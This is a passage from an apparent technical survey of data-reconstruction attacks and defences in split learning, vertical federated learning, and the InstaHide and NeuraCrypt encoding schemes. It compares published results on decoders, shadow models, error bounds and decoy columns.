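where N is the number of shares, x̃_i is the reconstruction from share i, and MSE is the squared error per pixel. On CIFAR-10 this reduced SSIM from 0.472 to 0.268 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The test used the same kind of diffusion model that the encoder had trained against, so it does not show how a different design would do.

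To defend against an attacker with unlimited data, a third version uses secret keys to choose how the client mixes and scatters the features. A decoder trained with the wrong key produced noise, with an SSIM of 0.19, compared with 0.77 for the right key. One share can therefore contain enough information to recover much of the image, and the attackers' limited training data probably contributed to the lower scores in the earlier tests. Accuracy fell from 91.1 per cent with two keys to 85.0 per cent with 16. An attacker who could query all 16 versions could still train a decoder for each.

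### Stronger and adaptive attackers

A defence that defeats one decoder may have removed the information, or may only have put it in a form that this decoder cannot use. Li and colleagues compared their method with others at several strengths, using the simplest of their four decoders and then the best. The table gives the strongest setting of each alternative on CIFAR-100, where the undefended network had 68.5 per cent accuracy:

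| Defence | Accuracy | Error, simplest decoder | Error, best decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | 58.4% | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | 57.8% | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Adversarial noise | 62.0% | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 62.1% | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Narrow layer alone | 58.0% | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| ResSFL | 67.5% | 0.072 | 0.050 |

The distance-correlation penalty seems to protect images against the simplest decoder as well as ResSFL does against the best one. A better decoder removes more than half of the penalty's protection. ResSFL is clearly the stronger defence, but its encoder was trained against decoders from the same family as those used to attack it.

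Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (2022), designed an attack specifically for defended features. The server can query the defended encoder and has images from the same distribution as the client's. It proceeds in three steps:

1. It trains an ordinary, undefended network on its own images. This *shadow model* provides clean features, z_s.
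2. It trains a second network, M, to turn the defended features z of the same images into clean ones, by minimising ‖M(z) − z_s‖².
3. It trains a decoder G on the cleaned features, by minimising ‖G(M(z)) − x‖². In practice, it alternates between this step and the previous one.

They tested it on adversarially trained encoders, Laplace noise and dropout. On CelebA faces, with the cut after the second block, the squared errors were:

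| Defence | Ordinary decoder | With cleaned features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | – |
| Adversarial training | 0.124 | 0.032 |
| Laplace noise | 0.172 | 0.090 |
| Dropout | 0.088 | 0.052 |

The cleaning network and the decoder together are a larger decoder with an extra training target. Apart from what faces have in common, anything they recover about a particular face must come from the defended features, so adversarial training had evidently left much of the information in place. One MNIST result also suggests that the ordinary decoder was a poor test. Against adversarial training at the first layer, its error was 0.442, worse than always guessing the average digit, which would give about 0.07, or 0.27 if pixels run from −1 to 1. Cleaning the features reduced the error to 0.132.

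The improvement shrank with depth. For faces under adversarial training, the cleaned features lowered the error by 0.045 at the third block but by only 0.003 after the layer that averages each channel over the whole image. Yang and colleagues recommend splitting the network at a deep layer and using stronger defences, but both have drawbacks. On CIFAR-10, increasing the strength of adversarial training from 1 to 5 reduced accuracy at the first block from 83.1 to 76.5 per cent. Hiding the network's design would not have helped much, since shadow models with other designs worked about as well.

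Attacks that use image generators have exposed some of the same weaknesses. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues tested two such attacks, their own PFO and the older GLASS, on face images with the network cut at an early layer. They tried both against NoPeek, the Siamese defence and DISCO. The Siamese defence pulls together the features of images with the same label, while DISCO trains a network to choose which channels to blank out before sending. DISCO gave little protection, and GLASS still reached a PSNR of 28.9 dB against it. The Siamese defence was also weak, but NoPeek considerably reduced the quality of both attacks' reconstructions.

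*DRAG* also tests NoPeek and DISCO on CLIP's image encoder, and its diffusion attack succeeded against the weaker settings of both. DISCO's blanked channels initially misled the search, because it tried to find an image that would produce zeros there. Once adapted to ignore those channels, DRAG gave the best reconstructions of the attacks compared. With NoPeek, the mismatch between the candidate's features and the client's was much smaller than usual throughout the search, presumably because the penalty had moved the features of different images closer together. A small mismatch is then weak evidence that the candidate is right. A decoder trained on NoPeek's features can learn to magnify those small differences, which may be why trained decoders did better against it in the tests by Li and colleagues.

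### Bounds on any attacker's error

A proof that covers every attacker would remove the need to anticipate the next decoder. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, derive one for an encoder whose output includes Gaussian noise. Fisher information measures how much the distribution of the output shifts when the input changes slightly. If J(x) contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the d input values, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the Fisher information matrix is

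I(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x) / σ²

Their leakage measure, dFIL, is the average of this matrix's diagonal entries. An attacker is *unbiased* if its estimates for any given record are right on average over the noise. The classical Cramér–Rao bound says that such an attacker's expected squared error per input value is at least 1/dFIL. For any attacker at all, Maeng and colleagues prove that

E[ ‖x̂ − x‖² / d ] ≥ 1 / ( E[dFIL(x)] + Tr(P)/d )

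where P is the Fisher information of the distribution that the records come from, also called the prior. It is larger when the records are easier to guess in advance.

Suppose each record is a patient's age, and ages follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The encoder doubles the age and adds noise with a standard deviation of 20. Then dFIL is 2²/20² = 0.01, so an unbiased attacker has a mean squared error of at least 100, or a typical error of at least 10 years. For a Gaussian, P is one over the variance, or 1/10² = 0.01. Any attacker's mean squared error is therefore at least 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50, or a typical error of at least about 7.1 years.

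If a 70-year-old's feature is received as 160, the unbiased attacker halves it and guesses an age of 80. An attacker who knows the age distribution averages 80 with the population mean of 50 and guesses 65. Over all patients, the second attacker's mean squared error is exactly 50, so no valid lower bound on that error can exceed 50 here.

The first bound fails for realistic attackers because they have no reason to be unbiased. If the client triples the noise to 60, the first bound becomes a squared error of 900, or 30 years. But someone who ignores the feature and always guesses 50 has a typical error of only 10 years. The second bound also covers this attacker, and gives a squared error of 90, or about 9.5 years.

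The second bound requires the client to know the prior as well as the attacker does. Suppose the attacker learns that the patients come from a clinic where ages have a standard deviation of 3. With the original noise, the bound falls to 1/(0.01 + 0.111) ≈ 8.3, or 2.9 years. A client using the general population would still calculate 7.1 years. The bound is also an average over records, so some patients may have much less protection.

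For images, the client has to estimate the prior from examples. Maeng and colleagues first smooth the images by adding a little noise, since the mathematics does not apply to raw images. With very little noise, attacks on CIFAR-10 achieved a lower error than the estimated bound allowed. The bound held when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, but it applied to the smoothed image rather than the original. An attacker who recovered the original perfectly would still have a squared error of 0.0625 against the smoothed image, so a bound at or below that level does not rule out a perfect copy of the original.

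The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how deep in the network the cut is made. Maeng and colleagues put a narrow layer at the cut, set the feature noise so that 1/dFIL was 10, and trained the network to tolerate that noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.7 per cent to 91.4 per cent with a middle cut and to 74.4 per cent with an early one. When they added noise to an ordinary network instead, accuracy fell to 22.1 per cent with the middle cut and 10.7 per cent with the early one. The value of 10 is not a realistic error for pixels between 0 and 1, since guessing grey everywhere would give a squared error of at most 0.25.

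The bound is also loose when the encoder keeps some directions and discards others, and it falls to zero without noise. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, replace it with

E[ ‖x̂ − x‖² / d ] ≥ (1/d) · Tr( (E[I(x)] + P)⁻¹ )

Suppose a record has two independent values, the prior information is 1 for each, and the encoder provides information of 100 about the first and none about the second. The older formula adds the information for both values before inverting and gives 2/(100 + 2) ≈ 0.02. The new one inverts each direction separately and gives ½(1/101 + 1/1) ≈ 0.50. The 0.50 figure is correct, because the attacker learns the first value almost exactly and nothing about the second. As the noise goes to zero, the new bound stays at 0.50, just as someone who knows a linear encoder still cannot calculate the part of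 the record that it removed.

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new bound held against trained decoders and a search guided by a diffusion model. It was often loose for deep, trained encoders, so better attacks may be possible, or the bound may miss some of the protection. Hwang and colleagues also derive a bound on the perceptual score LPIPS, but it barely changes as the encoder discards more.

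Without noise, the bound is above zero only if the encoder ignores the same directions for all records. A neural network usually ignores different directions for different images, so it may ignore few or none for every image. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat very weak directions as if the encoder discarded them. The resulting bound held in their tests but is no longer proven, because without noise even a faint signal can be enough to recover a value exactly.

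*Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) starts instead from the conditional entropy H(x|z), the uncertainty about the record that remains after seeing its features. The smallest squared error that any attacker can achieve is at least

(1/2πe) · exp( 2H(x|z) / d )

In the age example, the attacker's remaining uncertainty after seeing the feature is Gaussian with variance 50. Its entropy is ½ ln(2πe · 50), so the formula gives 50 again. For a neural encoder, the entropy is too hard to compute, so the method trains the network to increase a simpler lower bound on it. This approach also needs the right prior, since an attacker who knows about the clinic has less uncertainty to begin with. It also gives no useful figure when every record follows an exact rule, such as the second value always being three times the third. The entropy is then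 minus infinity and the formula gives a bound of zero, even if the attacker has no idea what the values are.

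## Parties that hold different columns about the same people

Suppose a bank wants to predict which customers will default on a loan, and a retailer has shopping records for the same people. Only the bank knows who has defaulted. In vertical federated learning, researchers call the bank the *active party* because it holds these labels and most of the model. They call the retailer the *passive party*.

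In the simplest version, the parties split the network at its first layer. The retailer multiplies each customer's row x, which has d columns, by a hidden weight matrix W and sends the bank z = xW. The bank does the same with its own columns, adds the two results and runs the rest of the network. The sum is what an ordinary first layer would compute from all the columns together, so the split does not reduce accuracy. During training, the bank returns the gradient g for z, and the retailer changes W to W − ηxᵀg, where η is the step size.

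### Records the bank cannot tell apart

The retailer's encoder is linear, but the bank doesn't know its weights or the records. In *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved that a bank with only its own data, its part of the model and the outputs it receives cannot reconstruct the retailer's columns if their values can be any numbers.

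The proof relies on the fact that the hidden weights can absorb a rotation of the records. If U is any orthogonal matrix, the records xU and the weights UᵀW produce

(xU)(UᵀW) = xW

After an update, the rotated weights become UᵀW − η(xU)ᵀg = Uᵀ(W − ηxᵀg), which is the rotated version of the retailer's new weights. The outputs therefore also agree at every later step, even if the bank sends false gradients. Once training has ended and the weights are fixed, any invertible matrix can replace U.

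For example, suppose a customer placed 3 orders and returned 4 items, and the retailer's weights are 2 and 1. The bank receives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. It would also receive 10 if the record were (−4, 3) and the weights were −1 and 2. If the step size times the bank's gradient is 0.1, the true weights become 1.7 and 0.6, and the alternative weights become −0.6 and 1.7. Applied to their respective records, both pairs give 7.5 the next time the retailer encodes this customer.

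The theorem assumes the bank knows nothing about the columns. Nobody can place −4 orders, so a bank that knew what the columns meant could rule out this alternative. The bank can also learn whatever a rotation leaves unchanged. In the example, the output fell by 2.5, which is 0.1 times the squared length of the record, so the record's length is 5. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024) show in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* that under plain gradient descent the outputs reveal inner products between records in the same way. With enough of these, the bank has the equivalent of a rotated copy of the retailer's table. It could then try the attacks on rotated tables, such as matching distances to known records or independent component analysis.

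Semenov and colleagues also correct a claim by Ye and colleagues that their impossibility proof extends to Adam and RMSprop, two popular training methods that scale each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. A rotation mixes the weights, which changes this scaling, so the outputs no longer match. Semenov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Adam still reaches an equally good model from the rotated starting point. But that result concerns accuracy, and the bank sees every step of training. They don't present an attack that uses the mismatch in outputs, but the impossibility proof doesn't cover networks trained with these methods.

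### Why yes-or-no columns stand out

Each column of outputs is a weighted sum of the retailer's columns. If the first layer has at least as many outputs as the retailer has columns, and its weight matrix has full rank, some weighted sum of the outputs gives back each original column exactly. The bank doesn't know which sum to take, and if the column could contain any numbers, it would not recognise the right one. But it can recognise a yes-or-no column, because that contains only zeros and ones, while almost any wrong sum takes many different values across thousands of customers.

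Suppose the retailer has one column for orders and another for whether the customer pays in instalments. The bank sees only the last column of this table:

| Customer | Orders | Pays in instalments | Outputs sent to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | (4, 5) |
| B | 5 | 0 | (5, 10) |
| C | 2 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| D | 4 | 0 | (4, 8) |

The bank guesses the answers for A and B, then works out which combination of outputs would produce them. If A is 1 and B is 0, the combination is two-thirds of the first output minus one-third of the second. This gives 1 for C and 0 for D, so the bank keeps this guess. If A is 0 and B is 1, the same calculation gives −0.2 for C and 0.8 for D. If both are 1, it gives 0.8 for both C and D. The bank rejects these two guesses because they give values other than 0 and 1, which leaves the correct column. It still has to work out what the column represents, but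 it may know which columns the retailer agreed to contribute.

With d columns, the bank needs to guess the answers for only d customers, which means trying about 2^d patterns. For n customers, the running time is proportional to nd·2^d. Ye and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for every table. However, a passive party may have few enough columns for the bank to try every pattern.

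In the later journal version, Ye and colleagues tested the attack on six tables in which the passive party held between 6 and 12 columns. The attack recovered every yes-or-no column without error, including the sex of credit-card customers and all 12 symptoms in a table of COVID cases. In a table of forest types, a category with four possible values was encoded as four yes-or-no columns. The attack found these columns and all their sums, which was enough to reconstruct the category. The 2022 version also reports full recovery of five yes-or-no columns from a mushroom table in which the passive party held 15 columns.

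The attack's running time depends on all the passive party's columns, not only the yes-or-no ones. Ye and colleagues timed the attack on a rented cloud machine for 10 to 28 columns, and each extra column roughly doubled the time. With 28 columns there are about 268 million possible patterns, and with 60 there are more than 10^18. Splitting an occupation column into 12 yes-or-no columns would multiply the number of patterns by about 2,000. A large retailer could easily have too many columns for this search, although a cleverer search might handle more. The bank can run the search for months, because it only has to save the outputs once.

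The attack also works on columns with more than two values if the bank knows what the values are, but with five possible values per column, the bank would have to try up to 5^d patterns. If several passive parties use encryption so that the bank sees only the sum of their outputs, the bank can attack the sum, where d is the total number of columns those parties hold.

### Noise and decoy columns

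When the retailer adds noise to its outputs, no combination gives exact zeros and ones, so the bank looks for the yes-or-no column that fits best. The table shows the share of entries this version of the attack got right at two noise levels, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. It also shows the accuracy of the bank's model under noise and under a decoy defence that Ye and colleagues propose.

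| Data | Attack, σ = 0.3 | Attack, σ = 0.9 | Model, no defence | Model, σ = 0.9 | Model, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 65.3% | 68.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| Credit-card customers | 53.4% | 47.6% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| Nursery applications | 58.8% | 54.7% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Forest types | 92.0% | 67.4% | 95.3% | 77.8% | 95.6% |
| COVID symptoms | 84.6% | 71.5% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
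| Monkeypox symptoms | 74.3% | 57.2% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 67.3% |

Some of the average attack scores under heavy noise may be no better than always guessing the more common answer. But on the forest data, the best runs still recovered over 95 per cent of entries correctly when the average was below 70 per cent.

In the decoy defence, the retailer first reduces its d columns to d − 1 combinations, so that an attacker can no longer recover its yes-or-no columns exactly. It then adds a random bit for each customer. The attacker's search returns these random bits as if they were a real column. With one decoy, the attack matched the real columns only about half the time, the rate expected of random bits.

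An attacker who expects a decoy can avoid its effect by keeping only the customers whose decoy bit is 0. The decoy adds nothing to their outputs, so the attacker can repeat the search on them. This recovered the real column with 93.8 per cent accuracy for bank customers and 97.7 per cent for credit-card customers. A second decoy lowered the accuracy for bank customers to 90.2 per cent but made no difference for credit-card customers. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend using enough decoys that hardly any two customers share the same set of decoy bits, which means 16 decoys for the 41,188 bank customers. The decoy column in the table above uses numbers of decoys chosen this way.

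This blocks the trick of selecting customers, but probably would not stop a more patient attacker. With 16 decoys, the outputs for the bank data combine 23 columns, fewer than the 28 for which Ye and colleagues timed the search, so the attacker could find all the decoys. Because the decoys are random, the attacker could then regress the outputs on them to estimate how much each one adds, subtract these amounts, and search what remains. Ye and colleagues did not test this.

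### What similar records or queries add

The search for yes-or-no columns requires a linear encoder, so it fails if the retailer keeps several layers with nonlinear steps between them. A learned decoder can handle such layers, but the bank needs some way to train it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *UIFV*, trained decoders for four kinds of attacker, each with something that the impossibility theorem rules out:

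- An attacker with queries and auxiliary data encodes similar records with the retailer's encoder and trains on the resulting pairs.
- An attacker with only auxiliary data trains a substitute encoder in the retailer's place, until the rest of the model predicts the right labels for the auxiliary records. It then trains a decoder on the substitute's outputs.
- An attacker with only queries makes up records from the column headings and plausible ranges.
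- An attacker with a few leaked records trains directly on these and their representations.

In the main tests, the passive party held half the columns and used a network with three fully connected layers. Yang and colleagues counted a reconstructed category as correct if it matched exactly, and a reconstructed number as correct if it was off by no more than a tenth of the column's range.

| What the attacker has | Bank customers | Census incomes | Credit-card customers |
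|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and auxiliary data | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Auxiliary data only | 95.7% | 80.8% | 96.0% |
| Queries only | 66.2% | 94.8% | 44.3% |
| Leaked records | 90.1% | 72.8% | 93.8% |
| Random guessing | 21.0% | 11.1% | 13.9% |

The scores compare the attack with random guessing, which is easy to beat. In a column where most people have nearly the same value, always guessing the typical value would do much better than guessing at random, so these scores overstate how much the attack learned about individuals.

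A little knowledge of the columns helps an attacker who can only query the encoder. An attacker who queried it with random numbers got only 27, 53 and 14 per cent of the entries right on the three data tables. Using the headings and plausible ranges raised this to the figures in the table. Categories were easier to recover than numbers, with 75 to 98 per cent correct compared with 27 to 82 per cent. An older attack that uses the encoder's weights got only 30 to 54 per cent of entries right, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its search getting stuck on poor solutions.

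Very few leaked records can be enough to reconstruct images. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, where each party held half of every image, a decoder trained on 8 leaked examples reached a PSNR of 19.3 dB, and 64 examples raised this to 22.3 dB. The attacker with only auxiliary data reached 25.6 dB, while the attacker who could also make queries reached only 23.8 dB. The attacker with queries could have ignored them and done just as well as the other, so its decoder was probably not the best possible.

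Semenov and colleagues are more optimistic about fully connected layers. They tested UnSplit, an attack in which the server knows only the design of the client's network and searches for both the weights and the input. Against a fully connected layer on MNIST, it matched the client's outputs almost perfectly (a squared error of 3 × 10⁻⁸), but the images it found looked nothing like the originals. The theorem predicts this ambiguity. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels, so its weights generally cannot compensate for a rotation of the whole image, and UnSplit recovered recognisable digits from it. Feature-space hijacking also failed when the client used fully connected layers.

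They conclude that changing the design can prevent reconstruction without any other defence, and the change lowered accuracy on MNIST only slightly, from 98.7 to 98.4 per cent. But UnSplit assumes little about the images beyond smoothness, and the hijacking attack failed because its training settled on a few kinds of image. The encoders Yang and colleagues inverted for their tables were also fully connected. Such layers may defeat an attacker who has to guess both the input and the weights, but they give little protection against one who has known pairs.

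Yang and colleagues also tested two defences designed for federated learning. PA-iMFL compresses and adds noise to what participants exchange, and VFLDefender weakens the link between gradients and training records. With either defence, the attacker with queries and auxiliary data still reconstructed 79 to 99 per cent of table entries correctly. On CIFAR-10, VFLDefender reduced that attacker's SSIM from 0.85 to 0.23, but also lowered task accuracy from 74.9 to 67.0 per cent. The SSIM for the attacker with a substitute encoder fell only from 0.89 to 0.87.

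### Sending only signs

In *HashVFL*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) choose a function that cannot be inverted. Each party replaces every output of its encoder with 1 if it is zero or more and −1 if it is negative, so (0.2, −1.7, 3.1) and (5.0, −0.1, 0.4) both become (1, −1, 1). This list of signs is called a hash code. For ten classes, they use codes as short as four signs, which allows only 16 different codes. Thousands of records must share each code, so nobody can recover a whole record from its code alone.

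The sign function makes training difficult because a slight change in an output almost never changes its sign. The calculated gradient is therefore zero, and the encoder learns nothing. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem with a *straight-through estimator*. The client still sends the signs, but it calculates the gradient as if the sign function had left its input unchanged. If the server's gradient for a sign is 0.3, the client uses 0.3 as the gradient for the output that produced the sign.

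Two additions help make short codes useful. The first, batch normalisation, centres each output around zero over a group of records, so that roughly half the records get a 1 and half get a −1. A sign that was the same for nearly everyone would carry little information. Without batch normalisation, accuracy on the three two-class tasks was about 50 per cent with four signs, no better than guessing. The second addition is a random target code for each class. Training rewards all parties for producing codes close to the target for the record's class.

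The table compares accuracy without the defence, with the shortest possible code and with 32 signs:

| Data | No defence | Shortest code | 32 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.0% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 76.2% | 70.8% | 76.1% |
| Facial expressions | 55.9% | 51.1% | 55.7% |
| Company bankruptcies | 50.3% | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| Advertisement clicks | 70.7% | 72.9% | 74.1% |
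| Film reviews | 73.6% | 69.7% | 73.1% |

The apparent gain on bankruptcies is weak evidence that hashing improves accuracy, because in the undefended version each party could send only one number per company, and the model did no better than chance on two balanced classes. On the images and reviews, the shortest codes lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and codes of 32 signs recovered nearly all of that loss.

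Qiu and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knows the encoder and searches for a smooth image whose outputs match a class's target code. None of the resulting images resembled a digit, whether the code had 4, 8 or 16 signs. But the search was weak, because it tried to make the outputs equal 1 or −1, when any numbers with the right signs would have matched, and it used no examples of real digits. A decoder trained on known pairs of images and codes could at least return the average image for each code. Qiu and colleagues suggest, but did not try, a stronger attack in which the attacker infers attributes from the code, describes them in a prompt and has an image generator draw the result.

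The codes still reveal the class, because training pulls them towards one target per class. With 16 signs, an attacker inferred the labels of CIFAR-10 photographs with 69.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.1 per cent from the original outputs. On MNIST, using the signs reduced the attacker's accuracy from 95.1 to 85.2 per cent. A bank that already holds the labels learns nothing new from the codes. But in HashVFL a neutral server may receive them, and it would learn something about who is likely to default.

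Longer codes also reveal which records are similar. If the encoder's weights were random, two inputs separated by an angle θ would get the same sign in any given position with probability 1 − θ/π. Inputs 45 degrees apart would differ in about a quarter of their signs, so someone with a long code for each customer could estimate the angle between any two customers' inputs. A trained encoder does not follow this formula exactly, but it must still give similar codes to customers who are similar for the purposes of the task.

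Qiu and colleagues also claim that taking signs satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ = 1 − e^(−ε/2). This cannot be right, because the encoder is fixed and adds no noise.

The shortage of codes also does not protect every column. If paying in instalments predicts default well, the retailer's encoder may learn an output that is positive for customers who pay that way and negative for those who don't. The sign of that output would reveal the column exactly, even though it revealed nothing else about the customer. Qiu and colleagues removed the categorical columns from both their tables before testing, so their results do not show how often this happens.

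## Images hidden by secret mixing or a secret random network

InstaHide, which Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed in 2020, blends several images, then publishes the size of each blended pixel and randomises its sign, whereas HashVFL sends the sign of each number and discards its size. NeuraCrypt, from 2021, passes pieces of an image through a secret random network and shuffles the results. With either InstaHide or NeuraCrypt, a hospital could put encoded images and their labels online and let anyone train a model on them. Researchers published an attack on each of these two schemes in the year it appeared. The attack on InstaHide reconstructs private images, while the attack on NeuraCrypt matches encodings to images the attacker already has.

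### How InstaHide encodes an image

InstaHide first scales every pixel to between −1 and 1. To encode a private image x₁, the owner picks a second private image, x₂, and k − 2 public images, p₁ to p_(k−2), such as photographs from the internet. The encoding is

m = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + … + λ_k p_(k−2))

The weights λ are random and add up to 1. The mask σ is a fresh random list of 1s and −1s, and ∘ means multiplying each blended pixel by the matching mask entry. The owner blends the labels of the two private images with the same weights, so an encoding might have the label "0.3 cat, 0.2 dog". Training needs many different blends, so the owner encodes each image again for every pass through the data, typically 50 or 100 times.

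Blending alone would not protect the images. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (Luo, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports that InstaHide's designers showed that averaging the blends containing a private image can restore it. Random signs prevent this because the flipped values average out to about zero. The designers considered the scheme secure when k is at least 4, and claimed that breaking it would take work proportional to the number of public images raised to the power k. With a million public images and k = 6, that would be 10³⁶ steps.

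### Recovering the private images

The random signs hide only one bit of each pixel, and an attacker doesn't need that bit. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) begin their attack by taking the absolute value of every pixel, which discards the signs.

Suppose three private images have the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 at the same pixel, and the owner blends them in pairs with equal weights and no public images. The blends are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The owner then flips signs at random and publishes −0.7, 0.5 and −0.4. An attacker who ignores the minus signs knows that the first two private values add up to 1.4, the first and third to 1.0, and the last two to 0.8, and only 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 fit all three sums.

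To write down these equations, the attacker has to know which encodings share a private image. Carlini and colleagues made their own encodings and trained a neural network to detect whether two encodings share a private image. It was right for 91 per cent of pairs. They used it to compare all the published encodings and group them by private image. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a group at once, which raised accuracy to 96 per cent. They then assigned every encoding to exactly two groups, because InstaHide always blends two private images.

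The published labels reveal most of the weights. A label of "0.3 cat, 0.2 dog" shows that the cat picture has a weight of 0.3 and the dog picture 0.2. If both pictures show cats, the label gives only the sum of their weights, and the attack assumes the weights are equal. The attacker then searches for the private images that best explain the encodings, treating the public images as noise.

Taking absolute values causes an error that more data does not remove. Luo and colleagues give the example of two pixels, −0.8 and 1, with weights 0.5 and 0.3. The blend is −0.1, so the attacker sees 0.1, but the attack's equation blends the pixels' absolute values, which gives 0.7. These errors distort the colours, and Carlini and colleagues trained a tiny network to correct them.

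InstaHide's designers had published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, using k = 6. Each private image therefore appeared in about 100 encodings. The attack took under an hour and produced nearly identical copies of all 100 images. Carlini and colleagues used a separate weakness in the InstaHide software's random-number generator to check the copies against the originals. All their tests used images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

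### Fewer encodings and shifted images

An owner could try to stop the attack by publishing fewer encodings of each image, and one of InstaHide's designers pointed out that the attack does much worse with about ten. Carlini and colleagues designed a second attack that needs only one encoding but requires access to all the public images. A neural network guesses the missing signs, much as software colours old photographs. The attacker then finds the public images that most resemble the blend and subtracts them. With k = 4 and 9,900 public images, this identified all three public images in the blend in 69 per cent of cases. When the guessed signs were also accurate, the subtraction left a near-perfect copy of the private image. The owner can prevent the subtraction by keeping the "public" images secret.

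Carlini and colleagues also argue that a larger k helps the attacker, because a blend of many public images behaves more like simple random noise. But they overlook that a larger k also gives each private image a smaller share of the blend, which weakens its signal relative to the noise.

Shifting, cropping or rotating the private images before each blend is a better defence against the original attack, because pixels from the same part of a picture no longer line up. Luo and colleagues designed their fusion-denoising attack for this case. They group the encodings with a network that pays more attention to the centre of the image, where cropping and shifting do less damage. A second network spreads the information in each pixel over its neighbours, so that the copies need to line up only roughly, then merges them and removes the noise. Luo and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 photographs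 and used it to attack other collections too. The table gives the SSIM between originals and reconstructions:

| Private images | Original attack, 10 encodings, small shifts | Fusion-denoising, 10 encodings, small shifts | Original attack, 50 encodings, large shifts | Fusion-denoising, 50 encodings, large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
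| STL-10 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| CelebA faces | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

Small shifts move a pixel by up to 5 per cent of the image's width, and large ones by up to 25 per cent. Much of the improvement comes from the better grouping. When Luo and colleagues gave the original attack their grouping network, it scored 0.51 on STL-10 with ten encodings, matching the full new attack. The scores also favour their method somewhat, because they trained it to raise SSIM. A network trained on animals and vehicles restored faces better than any other images it was tested on, so an attacker doesn't need training images much like the private ones.

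### How NeuraCrypt encodes an X-ray

Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt*, replaced blending with a neural network whose weights the hospital draws at random, never trains and keeps secret. The hospital encodes each X-ray in four steps:

1. It cuts the X-ray, which is 256 by 256 pixels, into 256 square patches.
2. It passes each patch through the secret network, which turns it into 2,048 numbers.
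3. It adds a secret random vector that depends on where the patch was, and applies a final layer.
4. It shuffles the 256 results, in a new order for each X-ray.

The encoding contains more numbers than the X-ray, so the protection depends on keeping the weights secret rather than on discarding information. The model trained on the encodings is a vision transformer, a type of network that can process patches in any order.

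Classifiers trained on the encodings performed about as well as those trained on the X-rays themselves. Yala and colleagues trained classifiers for five chest conditions on data from one hospital, and the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.80 with either raw or encoded images. When two hospitals pooled encodings made with different secret networks, the average was 0.82, the same as with pooled raw images. These results may not hold for 50 hospitals, because in Jiang and colleagues' tests, where each device also had its own encoder, accuracy fell as the number of devices grew.

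The privacy claim starts from an ideal encoder that randomly swaps each X-ray for another with the same diagnosis. Someone who saw only the encodings would learn nothing about the originals beyond their diagnoses. But building this encoder requires knowing every possible X-ray and its diagnosis in advance. Yala and colleagues approximate it with a random network and state that the ideal encoder's guarantee does not extend to this network.

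They therefore tested the network with their own attacks. In the main test, the attacker had X-rays and encodings but did not know which matched, and trained a copy of the encoder to produce outputs with the same distribution as the encodings. The copy's error was 0.43 times that of always predicting the average encoding when the target was a linear encoder, and 4.44 times when it was NeuraCrypt. An error so far above that of a constant guess suggests a weak attack as well as a strong encoder.

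With known pairs of X-rays and encodings, the ratio fell to 0.25. Yala and colleagues conclude that NeuraCrypt cannot withstand such an attack and that its security "relies on the lack of parallel data". The ratio measures only how well the copy predicts encodings, but they assume that anyone who learned the encoder could easily invert it to rebuild the X-rays.

### Matching X-rays to their encodings

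NeuraCrypt's designers published two challenges. In the first, the attacker receives a set of X-rays and their encodings in random order and has to match each X-ray to its encoding. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours.

A random network changes the numbers in a patch but leaves weak traces of simple statistics, such as how widely the values vary. To attack the scheme, Carlini and colleagues generated their own random encoders and trained a network to recognise these traces. The trained network was 70 to 80 per cent accurate at telling whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. Combining the evidence from all 256 patches identified matching images with 98 per cent accuracy. This still found the right partner for only about 2 per cent of the images, because a test that is wrong 2 per cent of the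 time flags about 200 wrong candidates out of 10,000.

The attackers next used the position vectors to undo the shuffling. NeuraCrypt adds the same vector to every patch from, say, the top left corner, so encoded patches from that corner resemble one another in all the X-rays. Undoing the shuffling made the comparisons more reliable and raised the share of correct matches to about half, and repeating these steps raised it further. The attackers could then train a copy of the encoder on the matched pairs, and compare its output for each X-ray with the published encodings to correct any remaining mistakes.

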